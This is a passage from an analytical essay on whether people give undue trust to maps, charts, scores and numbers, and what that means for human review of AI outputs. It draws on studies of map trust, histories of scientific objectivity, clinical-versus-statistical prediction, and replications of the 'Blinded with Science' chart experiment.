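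In a 2012 experiment by Ian Muehlenhaus, people compared maps in four styles and found the official, scientific-looking ones the most trustworthy. Harley would have predicted this, but those maps also had more layers of data and a full set of legends and sources. Readers may have trusted them because they contained more information.

Learning who made a graphic can change how useful people find it. Evan Peck and colleagues (2019) asked people in rural Pennsylvania to rank two maps and eight other graphics by usefulness, then revealed who had made them. Just under half changed their rankings. A *New York Times* map rose in the rankings of more liberal participants and fell in those of more conservative ones. More than a quarter of participants left their rankings alone because they considered the data objective regardless of who published it, a belief close to the one Harley attacked. Those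 who did change their rankings showed more concern about whether a source was reputable.

Few studies compare a map with words, and their results conflict. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Maps on Climate Information Communication*, showed 60 people eight social media posts each, four supporting climate science and four sceptical of it. When one group saw a post as text alone or with a photograph, the other group saw it with a map. On a four-point scale, people rated the posts with maps as significantly more trustworthy, whichever side the post took. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the difference could be large or slight.

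In *Effects of Modality of Misinformation and Debunking on Message Credibility and Memory*, Jang, Prestby and Pacheco found no such effect in a larger experiment. They gave 317 people a false news story about a fire in Central Park, as text alone, with a photograph taken on the ground, or with a satellite map. The three versions didn't differ significantly in credibility. The researchers had expected the map to make the story more credible by seeming realistic or authoritative, but found no sign of either. A second article correcting the story did reduce its credibility. Among people who never saw the correction, the illustrated versions lost credibility over the next four to seven days compared with the text version. The researchers suggest that their result may be specific to this one, rather sensational story. Meier (2017), in *Visualizations in Online News*, describes an earlier, smaller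 test of whether maps make news articles more credible, and calls it preliminary. Articles with maps scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

None of these experiments tests whether a map is more convincing than equivalent prose. Each added a map to a text, so readers of the map version had more to look at and possibly more information. A clean test would compare a map of ten districts and their infection rates with a table or paragraph containing the same names and rates. Until someone runs that test, the claim that people believe maps more than words remains plausible but largely unproven.

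Ratings of trust may not predict how people use a map, either. *Examining The Components of Trust in Map-Based Visualizations* (Xiong, Padilla and colleagues, 2019) tested this with people solving a crisis using a navigation app that showed either more or less information. How much they trusted a version didn't significantly predict which one they chose to use. Xiong and colleagues, who call the analysis preliminary, report that these choices depended more on how clear and thorough the app seemed and how much it disclosed. This fits the weak link between trust and reliance that Spillner and colleagues found with AI advice.

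### What happens when a map shows its doubts

The best recent experiment, reported in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026), varied how maps were drawn while keeping their subjects the same. Each of 161 Americans saw six maps, on subjects from binge drinking to housing, with a circle on each state representing its figure. For 82 participants, the circles had sharp edges. For the other 79, the edges became fuzzier as the estimate became less certain, and a legend explained this. The researchers assigned the levels of uncertainty at random within each region so that small states wouldn't always look doubtful. About 70% of the states on any one map had the same level of uncertainty.

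Participants rated each map on twelve adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest", using a scale Prestby (2024) developed in *Measuring trust in maps*. The results are odds ratios, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of a higher trust rating.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy circles against sharp circles | 0.37 |
| Mostly low uncertainty against sharp circles | 0.61 (not significant) |
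| Mostly moderate uncertainty against mostly low | 0.47 |
| Mostly high uncertainty against mostly low | 0.32 |

If a reader had a 50% chance of rating a sharp map above a certain level, the chance for a fuzzy map would be about 27% (an odds ratio of 0.37). Ratings of accuracy and correctness fell most. Ratings of fairness and honesty didn't change significantly, so readers seem to have doubted the figures more than the person who mapped them.

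This result gives Harley some support. Readers of the sharp maps had been told in the legends that the data came from samples, and so that the figures were estimates, but they still trusted their maps more than did readers whose maps showed the uncertainty in the circles. The result also counts against the suspicion that displays of uncertainty mainly impress people, at least for displays as prominent as these.

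But the fuzzy maps also contained extra information, since only they showed which estimates were weak. A sensible reader should report less trust in a map full of weak estimates, and some participants may have found blurred circles unpleasant or hard to read. Participants had no right and wrong maps to tell apart and no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether the fuzzy circles improved anyone's judgement. The result for low uncertainty is encouraging for mapmakers with good data, but 0.61 still points towards a loss of trust, which a larger study might confirm.

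### Maps that nobody drew

Generative AI raises Harley's question in a new form, because there may be no cartographer to make the omissions. In *Deep fake geography?*, Bo Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a generative model to produce satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, in the visual style of Seattle or Beijing. The images kept Tacoma's street plan, but the buildings and greenery were invented. Prestby cites the emergence of such "deepfake geographies" as one reason we need a good way to measure trust in maps.

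In *The Ethics of AI-Generated Maps* (2023), Yuhao Kang, Qianheng Zhang and Robert Roth examined maps from the image generator DALL·E 2 and found inaccuracies, misleading content, features nobody had asked for, and difficulty producing the same map twice. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so current systems may not make the same mistakes. A more lasting problem is the lack of a choice that someone can be held accountable for. Gomboust could have explained why the mansions got portraits. When an image generator leaves a village off a map, the omission may reflect a pattern in the training images rather than anyone's decision. Both studies examined the pictures and not their readers, so they don't show whether people trust such maps more or less than a cartographer's. A map with no human author might even seem closer to mechanical objectivity, the ideal that a procedure should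 replace personal judgement.

An AI system can also write code that plots real data, which avoids invented coastlines but still involves Harley's internal power. Suppose a map must show nine districts in three shades, and their unemployment rates are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 29%. If the system divides the range from 2 to 29 into three equal intervals, one district is dark and the other eight are pale. If it puts an equal number of districts in each shade, three are dark, including one with a rate of 8%. Both methods are standard, and both maps are accurate. If nobody specifies a method, the plotting software's default may determine whether one district looks troubled or three do.

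## Why do numbers and machine-made images seem more objective than a person's judgement?

When plotting software picks the cut-offs for a map of unemployment, nobody seems to have made a decision, so readers may trust the map more. Two histories trace how people came to value results that seem to have no author. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison studied the pictures in scientific atlases, and Theodore Porter studied the numbers that governments and professions use to justify what they do.

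### From perfect skeletons to torn tissue

A scientific atlas is a book of reference pictures that teaches specialists what a healthy liver, a species of orchid or a type of cloud looks like. No two livers are alike, so the atlas maker has to decide what to show. In *The Image of Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (1992) found that atlas makers changed their minds about how to make that decision.

In the eighteenth century, makers of scientific atlases followed an ideal that Daston and Galison call *truth-to-nature*. The anatomist Bernhard Albinus drew a skeleton from real bones but corrected whatever he found "less perfect", because he wanted to show the human skeleton in general rather than one person's. Atlas makers were proud of such corrections, which took long experience. But as the number of scientists grew, they idealised the same things in different ways and their pictures began to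 conflict, as Galison notes in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, an essay for John Brockman's *Possible Minds* project.

From about the 1830s, atlas makers increasingly distrusted their own corrections, because a scientist who tidied up a specimen might be tidying it to fit a theory. Followers of the new ideal, mechanical objectivity, turned to tracings, photographs and self-recording instruments to keep their theories out of the images. The physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who used such instruments to draw curves of the pulse and breathing, predicted in 1878 that graphs would soon replace words for describing any change. Another physiologist, Otto Funke, drew the yellow tinge at the edge of his microscope's view even though he knew it came from the lens, as Galison (2014) recounts in *Scientific Forms of Sight*.

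Erwin Christeller's 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs shows most clearly that people wanted photographs to be free of human intervention more than they wanted a good likeness. One picture shows a tumour at the outlet of the stomach, on a slice of tissue with ragged edges. Christeller could have had the edges trimmed, but he left them to show the limits of his technique. He admitted that his colour printing was crude and that drawings had many advantages. A good artist could have produced a better likeness, but readers couldn't have known what the artist had changed, so Christeller considered photographs far superior as proof. Daston and Galison write that "Nonintervention, not verisimilitude" was at the heart of mechanical objectivity.

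The ragged edge is good evidence that nobody trimmed it, but not that Christeller chose a typical tumour or cut it in a revealing place. He removed specks of dust from the pictures and supervised the photographers and engravers throughout. A reader who took the ragged edge to mean that no judgement had gone into the picture would have given the picture unearned authority.

When X-rays began to appear in malpractice suits around 1900, American surgeons worried that juries would believe the images even when they were misleading. Moving the tube, the plate or the patient could make a deformity look worse than it was. One surgeon warned that "usefulness and infallibility are not identical". Some wanted witnesses to swear to the position of the equipment, and the American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read X-rays themselves. This is the closest that Daston and Galison's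 article comes to evidence about an audience, but it records only the surgeons' fears about what jurors would believe. The surgeons also had their own reasons to criticise the evidence, because they risked being sued.

### Why experts brought interpretation back

An atlas that shows individual specimens without correcting them is hard to use. A doctor who saw an odd shadow on an X-ray couldn't tell from one reference picture whether it meant disease or just an unusual healthy patient. The radiologist Rudolf Grashey therefore printed a series of rare but healthy variations and left his readers to work out where the normal range ended. Daston and Galison conclude that atlas makers like Grashey had passed judgement on to the reader rather than eliminating it.

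During the twentieth century, many scientists adopted a third ideal, *trained judgement*, in which an expert openly interprets or alters an image using skills that other people can learn. Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, who made an atlas of skull X-rays in the 1960s, argued that showing a skull exactly as it appeared could hide a dangerous lesion. Robert Howard and his colleagues, who mapped the Sun's magnetic fields, said that their raw images were too distorted to use and that removing the instrument's errors took a certain "subjectivity". These experts intervened to show a particular object more accurately, whereas Albinus had tried to show an ideal one.

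The newer ideals didn't eliminate the older ones. A 2008 American Scientist review of Daston and Galison's book *Objectivity* points out that field guides still show an idealised member of each bird species.

The t-SNE map of complaint letters has a flaw much like Funke's yellow edges, because t-SNE can draw wide gaps between groups that barely differ. Funke knew that his lens caused the edges, but a hospital manager usually doesn't know that t-SNE can create these gaps. An analyst following mechanical objectivity would publish the map as the software drew it, while one using trained judgement would mark the gaps that the letters don't support and sign the result.

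### Numbers for people who don't trust each other

Daston and Galison's history is about pictures, and Porter gave a parallel account of numbers in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). His summary of it, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), calls quantification a "technology of distance". People who work closely together can settle a question by talking, because they know whose opinion to rely on. Strangers can't do that, so they prefer explicit rules that anyone can apply. A hospital manager may believe a nurse with twenty years' experience who says a ward is struggling, but a ministry in another city will probably ask for a figure.

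Porter argues that strict numerical rules mostly appeal to professions that outsiders distrust and that are too weak to resist outside pressure. He also sees some truth in the common view that the social sciences adopted statistics to be more like physics. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would be better off relying on an accountant's judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories instead, and the accountants largely lost.

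Stronger groups have kept more freedom to use their own judgement. Victorian accountants and actuaries in Britain fended off standard accounting rules for insurance firms by appealing to their own skill, according to *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book. Ravetz also describes Porter's chapter on high-energy physicists, who work in one of the most mathematical fields but rely heavily on personal knowledge of one another when they decide which results to believe.

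Porter's most telling example may be parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy. It was one of the first branches of psychology to use statistical tests, because its claims were so suspect that researchers needed any sign of objectivity they could get. The tests served this purpose whether or not telepathy exists.

### The Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's main evidence is the early history of cost-benefit analysis, which the US Army Corps of Engineers developed for dams and waterways before economists took it up. Under a long-standing system of patronage, members of Congress wanted projects for their districts, so they seldom looked closely at the Corps's calculations. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded its costs before construction could begin.

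That rule sounds mechanical, but the ratio depends on choices. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. Benefits in the distant future are worth less today, so the analyst discounts them at an interest rate r:

present value = yearly benefit × [1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵⁰] ÷ r

For the same dam on the same river, the benefits are worth about $12.9 million at a 3% discount rate and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.29, so the dam passes. At 5%, the benefits are worth about $9.1 million and the ratio is 0.91, so it fails.

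The Corps' opponents challenged such choices. Electricity companies, which saw public dams as unfair competition, argued that the Corps had exaggerated the value of the dams' power by ignoring how demand varies during the day. Railway companies objected to canals. Together, the two industries made the Corps explain its sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They stopped few projects, but their questions made it hard for the Corps to defend its decisions as professional discretion, so it had to explain its methods in more and more detail.

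Rivalry within the government caused worse trouble. On the Kings River in California, both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to build the same large dam. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was supposed to depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. The two agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another such fight, officials pushed for uniform methods and increasingly hired academic economists to apply them.

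The case supports Porter's claim that agencies adopted strict rules because of distrust, not because engineers naturally want to quantify everything. It is weaker evidence that people believe numbers too readily, since the companies and agencies involved attacked each other's figures for years. They had expertise and a motive that a lone reviewer of an AI dashboard may lack. The figures also did some good by exposing assumptions that the Corps could keep private under the patronage system.

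### What the two histories predict about AI

Together, the two histories suggest that reviewers are likely to defer most to a score or chart when they are far from the case, have to answer to outsiders, and can't see the choices behind the result. This is an inference, because neither history was written to explain how people review AI outputs.

Distance matters because it removes other grounds for an opinion. A nurse who has spoken to the families can compare a severity score with what they told her, while a regulator comparing forty hospitals may have only the scores. Having to answer to outsiders matters because a score is easy to defend. A manager who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong will have to explain the decision to the board, while one who follows a wrong score can say that everyone followed the procedure. When the choices behind a score are hidden, readers can't tell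 from the figure that it is one possible reading of the letters.

These conditions may work in different ways. Hidden choices could make reviewers trust a score more, while pressure from a board could make them follow a score they privately doubt. A questionnaire about trust would miss the second effect. Pressure from outsiders could also make reviewers more careful, especially if the outsiders ask whether the decision was right and not just whether the reviewer followed the procedure. An experiment could test this by giving people the same content as either a score or a sentence, and telling some of them they would have to justify their decisions to an outside panel.

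*From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, uses the atlas makers' three ideals to analyse claims about objective machines. Christin also studied newsrooms and criminal courts in the United States and France. Stanford News (2017) reports that managers liked to describe their organisations as data-driven, but people's use of the algorithms was more complicated. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. This fits Porter's account, because judges have high standing and the defendant is in front of them. But Christin observed only four courts, and for-profit companies had made some of the tools, which may have given court staff another reason for caution.

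Radiologists don't simply defer to machines either. In *Trained Judgements*, Anichini and Kotras (2024) observed and interviewed French radiologists and found that AI detection tools had a built-in, fixed definition of a normal body that conflicted with medical practice. Grashey had avoided such a definition by printing many healthy variations. The radiologists judged the tools by whether they could resolve uncertainty without forcing every case into one of two categories. Anichini and Kotras conclude that an AI tool's objectivity depends on how people use it.

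AI has not removed human judgement from these images either. Developers train medical systems on labels that serve as the correct answers. *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, a study based on interviews and observation, found that developers value those labels partly for the quality of the expert judgements in them. A system trained this way repeats many doctors' readings without showing whose they were or where the doctors disagreed.

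In 1901 Alexander Bruce left all labels off the photographs in his atlas of the spinal cord so that they could "speak for themselves". In *The Objective Function* (2022), the anthropologist Emanuel Moss describes a similar attitude among machine-learning researchers. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World* (2024) builds on his work to explain why a risk score can seem to need no defence. If each person had a true probability of reoffending, developers could justify a model's design by showing that its scores came close to that number. The paper denies that such a number exists, so developers have to justify their choices of data and method directly. Suppose 40% of men under 25 reoffend, but only 20% of people with steady jobs do. A 23-year-old man with a steady job belongs to both groups, and his score will depend partly on which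 facts the developers chose to include.

A score can also change what a reviewer thinks the decision is about. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues that scores for the risk of reoffending presuppose legal formalism, roughly the view that judges decide cases by applying fixed rules to facts, and that they blur the line between deciding liability and sentencing. A judge who distrusts a score could therefore still end up focusing on how likely the person is to reoffend.

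### When a score has earned its authority

People may also defer to scores because scores are often right. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a patient will recover. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the facts and forms an impression, while in the mechanical or statistical method, a formula combines them. Meehl was a psychotherapist and thought that clinicians had unique powers, but he doubted that these would show in straightforward prediction. His 1954 book drew on the roughly twenty studies then available and concluded that formulas do better, which later research has largely confirmed.

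*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 such studies. By Galison's account, the formula matched or beat the experts in 128 of them (94%). A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in most their advantage was small or absent. Even so, a reviewer who always sided with an impressive expert against a tested formula would make more mistakes.

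Galison replies that science has not moved steadily from judgement to calculation. In the 1930s, trained observers could sort the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any set of rules. This is a fair point about history, but software has since become very good at sorting images, so it is a poor argument for preferring experts now. He also argues, more convincingly today, that accuracy is one virtue among several, and that a defendant can't properly challenge a score if the formula is a trade secret. Physicists had a similar problem after the Second World War, when Kodak and Ilford made excellent film for recording particle tracks but wouldn't reveal what was in it.

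More importantly, the studies that Meehl and his successors reviewed compared methods of prediction and not formats. Either method can produce either format:

| Method | As a sentence | As a score |
|---|---|---|
| A psychologist's impression | "He will probably reoffend." | Risk: 70% |
| A tested formula | "Of 100 people with his record, about 70 reoffended." | Risk: 70% |

The research gives a reason to prefer the formula to the psychologist's impression, but not to prefer a score to a sentence. Someone who sees only "Risk: 70%" can't tell whether it came from the formula or the psychologist's guess. If people trust every such figure because formulas have a good record, they will also trust the guess, even though it was never tested.

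The results also do not show that leaving people out entirely improves predictions. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd stress Meehl's distinction between gathering information and combining it. The formula only has to combine the information, which can include an interviewer's ratings of the person.

A score deserves authority when someone has checked its predictions for new cases against what later happened. If about 70 of every 100 people scored at a 70% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend, the score can be read as a probability. If it also predicts better than experts do on the same cases, a reviewer has good reason to give it more weight than their opinions.

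A language model that gives a complaint letter a severity of 3.8 may not have passed any test of this kind. Žliobaitė (2025) describes AI methods as learned measuring instruments, which learn from data how inputs map to readings instead of using a fixed function based on physics. Unlike a thermometer reading, a 3.8 can't be interpreted from first principles, so the hospital has to test what it means. It could check whether an independent investigator who never sees the scores upholds high-scoring complaints more often. The investigator's verdict is also a judgement, but agreement with it would be better evidence for the scores than their decimal point is.

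## Does a chart persuade people more than the same facts in words?

"Blinded with Science", a 2014 paper by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, became the best-known evidence that people believe a claim more readily when a chart comes with it. It reports experiments that used a chart with two bars, showing two numbers already in the text. Because the chart added no information, the experiments came close to testing the effect of appearance alone.

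### A cold remedy, with and without bars

Tal recounts the experiments in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), an article about jury trials. In the first, 61 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a paragraph about a new drug. According to the paragraph, the maker's trials showed a drop of forty percent in the common cold, "from eighty seven to forty seven percent". Half also saw a bar chart of the two figures. Everyone then rated the drug's effectiveness from 1 to 9 and answered yes or no to whether it would reduce illness.

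Of the people who saw the chart, 28 of 29 (96.55%) answered yes, compared with 21 of 31 (67.74%) of those who didn't. The decimals make the result look firmer than it is, because with groups that small the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 47 percentage points. The average effectiveness rating rose from 6.12 to 6.83, which only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.04).

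The second experiment, with 56 Cornell students, used two versions of the chart, one with an axis that started at 50%, which made the drug's effect look larger. The axis made no difference, but students who saw either chart rated the drug at 5.75 on average, compared with 4.66 for those who saw no chart. The gap was wider among students who agreed with the statement "I believe in science". Tal concludes that people learn at school to associate graphs with science and so trust them. In a third experiment, 57 shoppers estimated how long an anti-inflammatory drug would last. Those who saw its chemical formula said about six hours, and the others said about four.

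The Jury Expert also printed a reply from someone who prepares graphics for court trials and thought Tal's chart was poor. The chart left out the 40% drop and had no figures on its bars, so it held less information than the paragraph. The reply offered a chart of the same results that showed the share of people who stayed healthy, which rises from 13% to 53%, because "300% healthier" sounds better than "40% less sick". Outside a laboratory, people who make charts to persuade usually change the content as well as the format.

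### What became of the paper

In 2018 a Cornell committee found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct. According to the broadcaster KQED, this included misreporting data, using problematic statistical techniques and failing to preserve research results. The medical journal JAMA retracted six of his studies because Cornell couldn't vouch for them without the original data. Lee counted 13 retracted papers and 15 corrected ones in *Cornell University Food Scientist Brian Wansink Just Had Six More Studies Retracted* (2018). Wansink said in Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018) that he had made errors such as giving the wrong ages for preschool children.

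"Blinded with Science" had not been retracted as of March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). FORRT's replication atlas entry for *Blinded with science* lists one failed replication and mentions no retraction. Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and found the same results. The findings against Wansink are therefore not direct evidence against this paper, and its small samples are a better reason for caution.

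### Four replications

Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, expected Tal and Wansink's result to hold up and wanted to know why. They suspected that the bars helped readers understand how well the drug worked. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two versions were informationally equivalent, but nobody had shown that they were computationally equivalent. If the chart made the drop easier to understand, its readers had a good reason to rate the drug differently.

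Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out. About half an hour after the students in the second experiment rated the drug, they were asked by what percentage it reduced illness, and both groups did about equally well. Dragicevic and Jansen object that the answer, twenty, was one of only three numbers in the paragraph, so students could remember it without understanding it. The sample was also too small to show that the groups were equal, since the chart could have lowered the share of correct answers by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 30.

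Their own test asked participants to imagine 20 people who were all going to catch a cold and to estimate how many still would if everyone took the drug. For a fall from 87% to 47%, the correct share is 47 ÷ 87, or 54%, so the best answer is 11. They scored each answer by its distance from the truth in log-odds:

error = | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(p\* ÷ (1 − p\*)) |

where p is the share in the participant's answer and p\* is the correct share. An answer of 11 scores 0.04 and an answer of 5 scores 1.26.

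They ran four experiments with 623 people in total. In the first, the version without the chart was only the paragraph, with every figure spelled out in words. The other three copied Tal and Wansink's second experiment, in which the drug cuts illness from 83% to 63%. In that design, one group saw a chart, and the other instead read an extra sentence that repeated both figures as numerals. This comes close to the clean comparison of formats that the studies of maps lacked.

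| Experiment | Participants | Text-only version | Belief in the drug with the chart | Average error with the chart ÷ without it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, from 32 countries | Figures in words | No sign of an increase | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164, from the same online platform | Figures in words and numerals | No sign of an increase | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176, from the same online platform | Figures in words and numerals | No sign of an increase | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
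| 4 | 160, all in the United States | Figures in words and numerals | Lower | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

In the first experiment, 87% of the people who saw the chart believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 90% of those who didn't. With samples of that size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 8, well short of the 29-point rise in the original. But 90% of people already believed without the chart, which left little room for a rise, so the ratings on a nine-point scale are a fairer test. In the second experiment, people without the chart gave an average rating of about 6.5, which left plenty of room, and the chart still produced no increase.

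The original results and the replications differ most among people who saw no chart. Tal and Wansink's text-only students gave the drug 4.66, nearly two points less than the matching group in the replication. In their first experiment, 10 of the 31 people without a chart thought the drug wouldn't work, a much higher proportion than Dragicevic and Jansen ever found. So the original effect may come more from unusually doubtful readers of plain text than from credulous readers of charts. Dragicevic and Jansen can't explain the difference. They had wondered whether the cause was their international participants, but their fourth experiment used Americans from Mechanical Turk, as Tal and Wansink's first had, and the chart lowered belief.

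To find out why, Dragicevic and Jansen wrote to 19 participants whose belief in this drug didn't match their view of whether such a drug was possible. Of the eight who replied from the text-only group, six said the numbers suggested an effective drug. Three replied from the chart group. Two of them said the reduction was too small to call the drug effective, and that small samples or uncontrolled variables might explain it. Dragicevic and Jansen wonder whether the label "Control" under one bar reminded people that they were looking at a clinical trial. If so, the chart's scientific look encouraged scrutiny, the opposite of what Tal proposed, but three replies are far too few to establish this.

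### Did the chart help people understand?

Dragicevic and Jansen pooled the four experiments and concluded that the chart most likely improved understanding slightly and very likely reduced belief. The evidence for better understanding comes mainly from the first experiment, in which readers without the chart had to extract the figures from words. When readers without the chart were also given numerals, the chart's advantage shrank or disappeared. The second experiment's test was also flawed, because many participants seem to have entered the number of people who would stay well instead of the number who would get sick. In the third, participants used a slider to set the number of sick people in a row of icons, and these reversed answers largely disappeared.

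Better understanding may not explain Tal and Wansink's result. It would raise belief only if people without the chart underestimated the drug. In the first replication, people without the chart made errors in both directions. Their average answer was 9.2 out of 20, almost the same as the 9.1 among people who saw the chart. Correcting errors in both directions makes readers more accurate but not more favourable on average.

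Dragicevic and Jansen therefore argue that future researchers who claim a chart biases judgement must also show that it doesn't aid understanding. They suggest comparing the two effects on the same standardised scale. That comparison depends on a good test of understanding, but their participants took the test after rating the drug, so some may have worked out the answer only when they had to.

### The parallel case of brain images

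Psychologists' research on brain images had already followed a similar course. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three invented news articles, each with a conclusion that its data didn't support. In one, the evidence that television improves mathematical skill was that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Every student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with neither.

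In an experiment done years before "Blinded with Science", students found an article's reasoning most convincing when it appeared beside a brain image. A bar chart raised their rating of how well the article was written from 2.77 to 2.90 on a four-point scale, but they found the reasoning no sounder than with text alone.

McCabe and Castel next tested whether the brain image persuaded readers simply because it was complicated. They gave 128 students articles with either a brain image or an equally colourful contour map of the same activity. The brain image did better, but the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance which picture will do better. In their third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to catch criminals. Those who saw a brain image agreed more that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector, by 0.26 points on the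 four-point scale.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated that third experiment ten times with 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original, they estimated the effect at 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The individual results ranged from −0.06 to 0.32, about as much variation as chance would produce. The highest came from a test on 68 members of the public, and a team that had run only that test could have reported a success.

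Written references to the brain had a larger effect than brain images. Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of a 2008 experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to poor explanations. One explanation concerned the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know. The poor version merely restated the finding, and the added words attributed it to "frontal lobe brain circuitry". Such additions raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. Michael and colleagues suggest that the brain image may have added little because the BBC article already contained such language.

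The more recent *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) supports the effect of neuroscience language but limits it. In a preregistered online study, which aimed for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from only 430, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. In a classroom exercise that 887 students did over 15 years, the irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2. The exercise covered only one phenomenon, the curse of knowledge, and the results varied a good deal from year to year.

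Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild overall effect and that images had less influence than text. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and felt understanding by about 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with the conclusion by only 0.09. A reviewer might therefore feel better informed after seeing an impressive display but still make almost the same decision.

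### Whom do charts persuade?

An average effect near zero could result from opposite effects on different people. Anshul Pandey and colleagues compared charts with tables in an experiment published in 2014. They had expected charts to be more persuasive in general, according to Fratamico's summary of the work in *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (2014). Dragicevic and Jansen report that charts were more persuasive to people who started out neutral or favourable towards the claim, while tables were more persuasive to people who already opposed it. Pandey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the charts' advantage came from their appearance or from giving readers more information.

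Dragicevic and Jansen looked for the same pattern in their fourth experiment by asking participants whether a large pharmaceutical company could develop a drug that prevents colds. Relative to text, the chart was less persuasive among people who thought this unlikely than among those who were neutral. This result agrees with Pandey and colleagues, but Dragicevic and Jansen are wary of it. Oddly, among people who saw only text, prior doubts about such a drug made almost no difference to belief in the one they read about.

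If the pattern holds for people who review AI outputs, a chart would persuade reviewers least when they already doubt the result. It would persuade them more when they have no view yet, which may be true of a hospital manager on the first morning with 400 letters. Nobody in these studies had a job like that, so this is only a guess.

When researchers ask people directly, they also find no general deference to charts. Participants in *Trustworthy by Design* (2025) tended to trust charts that they found clear and that cited a source they considered credible, but they disagreed about whether plain, data-heavy charts deserve more trust than decorated infographics. *UncertaintyVis* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who had used automatically generated charts that display uncertainty. Nine were positive or neutral about them. One used the chart to check a reading of the text, which is a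 good reason to feel more confident. Two were indifferent, and another said that the charts "destroyed trust" because they took longer to understand than the text and were less exact.

### How large could a general effect be?

The evidence is against simple charts having a strong, general effect on belief. The positive results come from small samples in one laboratory, while the replications had about five times as many people as the two original chart experiments together and found no increase in belief. A small effect remains possible, especially for particular readers. The meta-analysis of neuroscience suggests a rough size for a small effect, 0.09 standard deviations. If a reviewer accepted 60% of an AI's wrong outputs, and an impressive format increased the reviewer's inclination to agree by that amount, the share would rise to about 63%. The reviewer would not notice the change, but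 a health service that handled 10,000 wrong outputs a year would approve about 340 more of them. Dragicevic and Jansen's pooled result is evidence against even an increase this small for their two-bar chart, but other charts or other readers might still show one.

The replications also leave a good deal untested. Both versions of the drug trial contained the same figures, so comparing them could not show whether people give extra weight to numbers as such. The chart had two bars, which almost anyone can read and compare with the text. Most people can't check a cluster map or a network diagram this way, and they may respond to it differently. Brain images are the closest test of this, since few readers can interpret one, and there the effect almost vanished. But those readers also had an ordinary news article, whereas someone looking at a map of 400 letters may have only the map.

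The source matters too. Participants were judging a drug company or a team of scientists, and some distrusted the pharmaceutical industry whatever the format. None of these experiments presented its chart as the work of an AI, so they can't show whether a chart makes people forget that a machine interpreted the data or reminds them of it. They also measured what participants said they believed about a claim, and nobody had to approve or reject anything. The drug experiments didn't include a false version of the trial for participants to catch.

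## Do people give extra weight to whatever is expressed as a number?

The experiments with drug charts left open whether people give extra weight to numbers themselves. Hospital managers often have to weigh a number against information that isn't numerical. Suppose a manager has money for one more nurse. An AI system rates the average severity of complaints at 3.8 on ward A and 3.1 on ward B, while the senior nurses' notes describe the staff on ward A as tired and those on ward B as close to resigning. A manager who chooses ward A may have good reasons, or may simply find the two numbers easier to compare than the notes.

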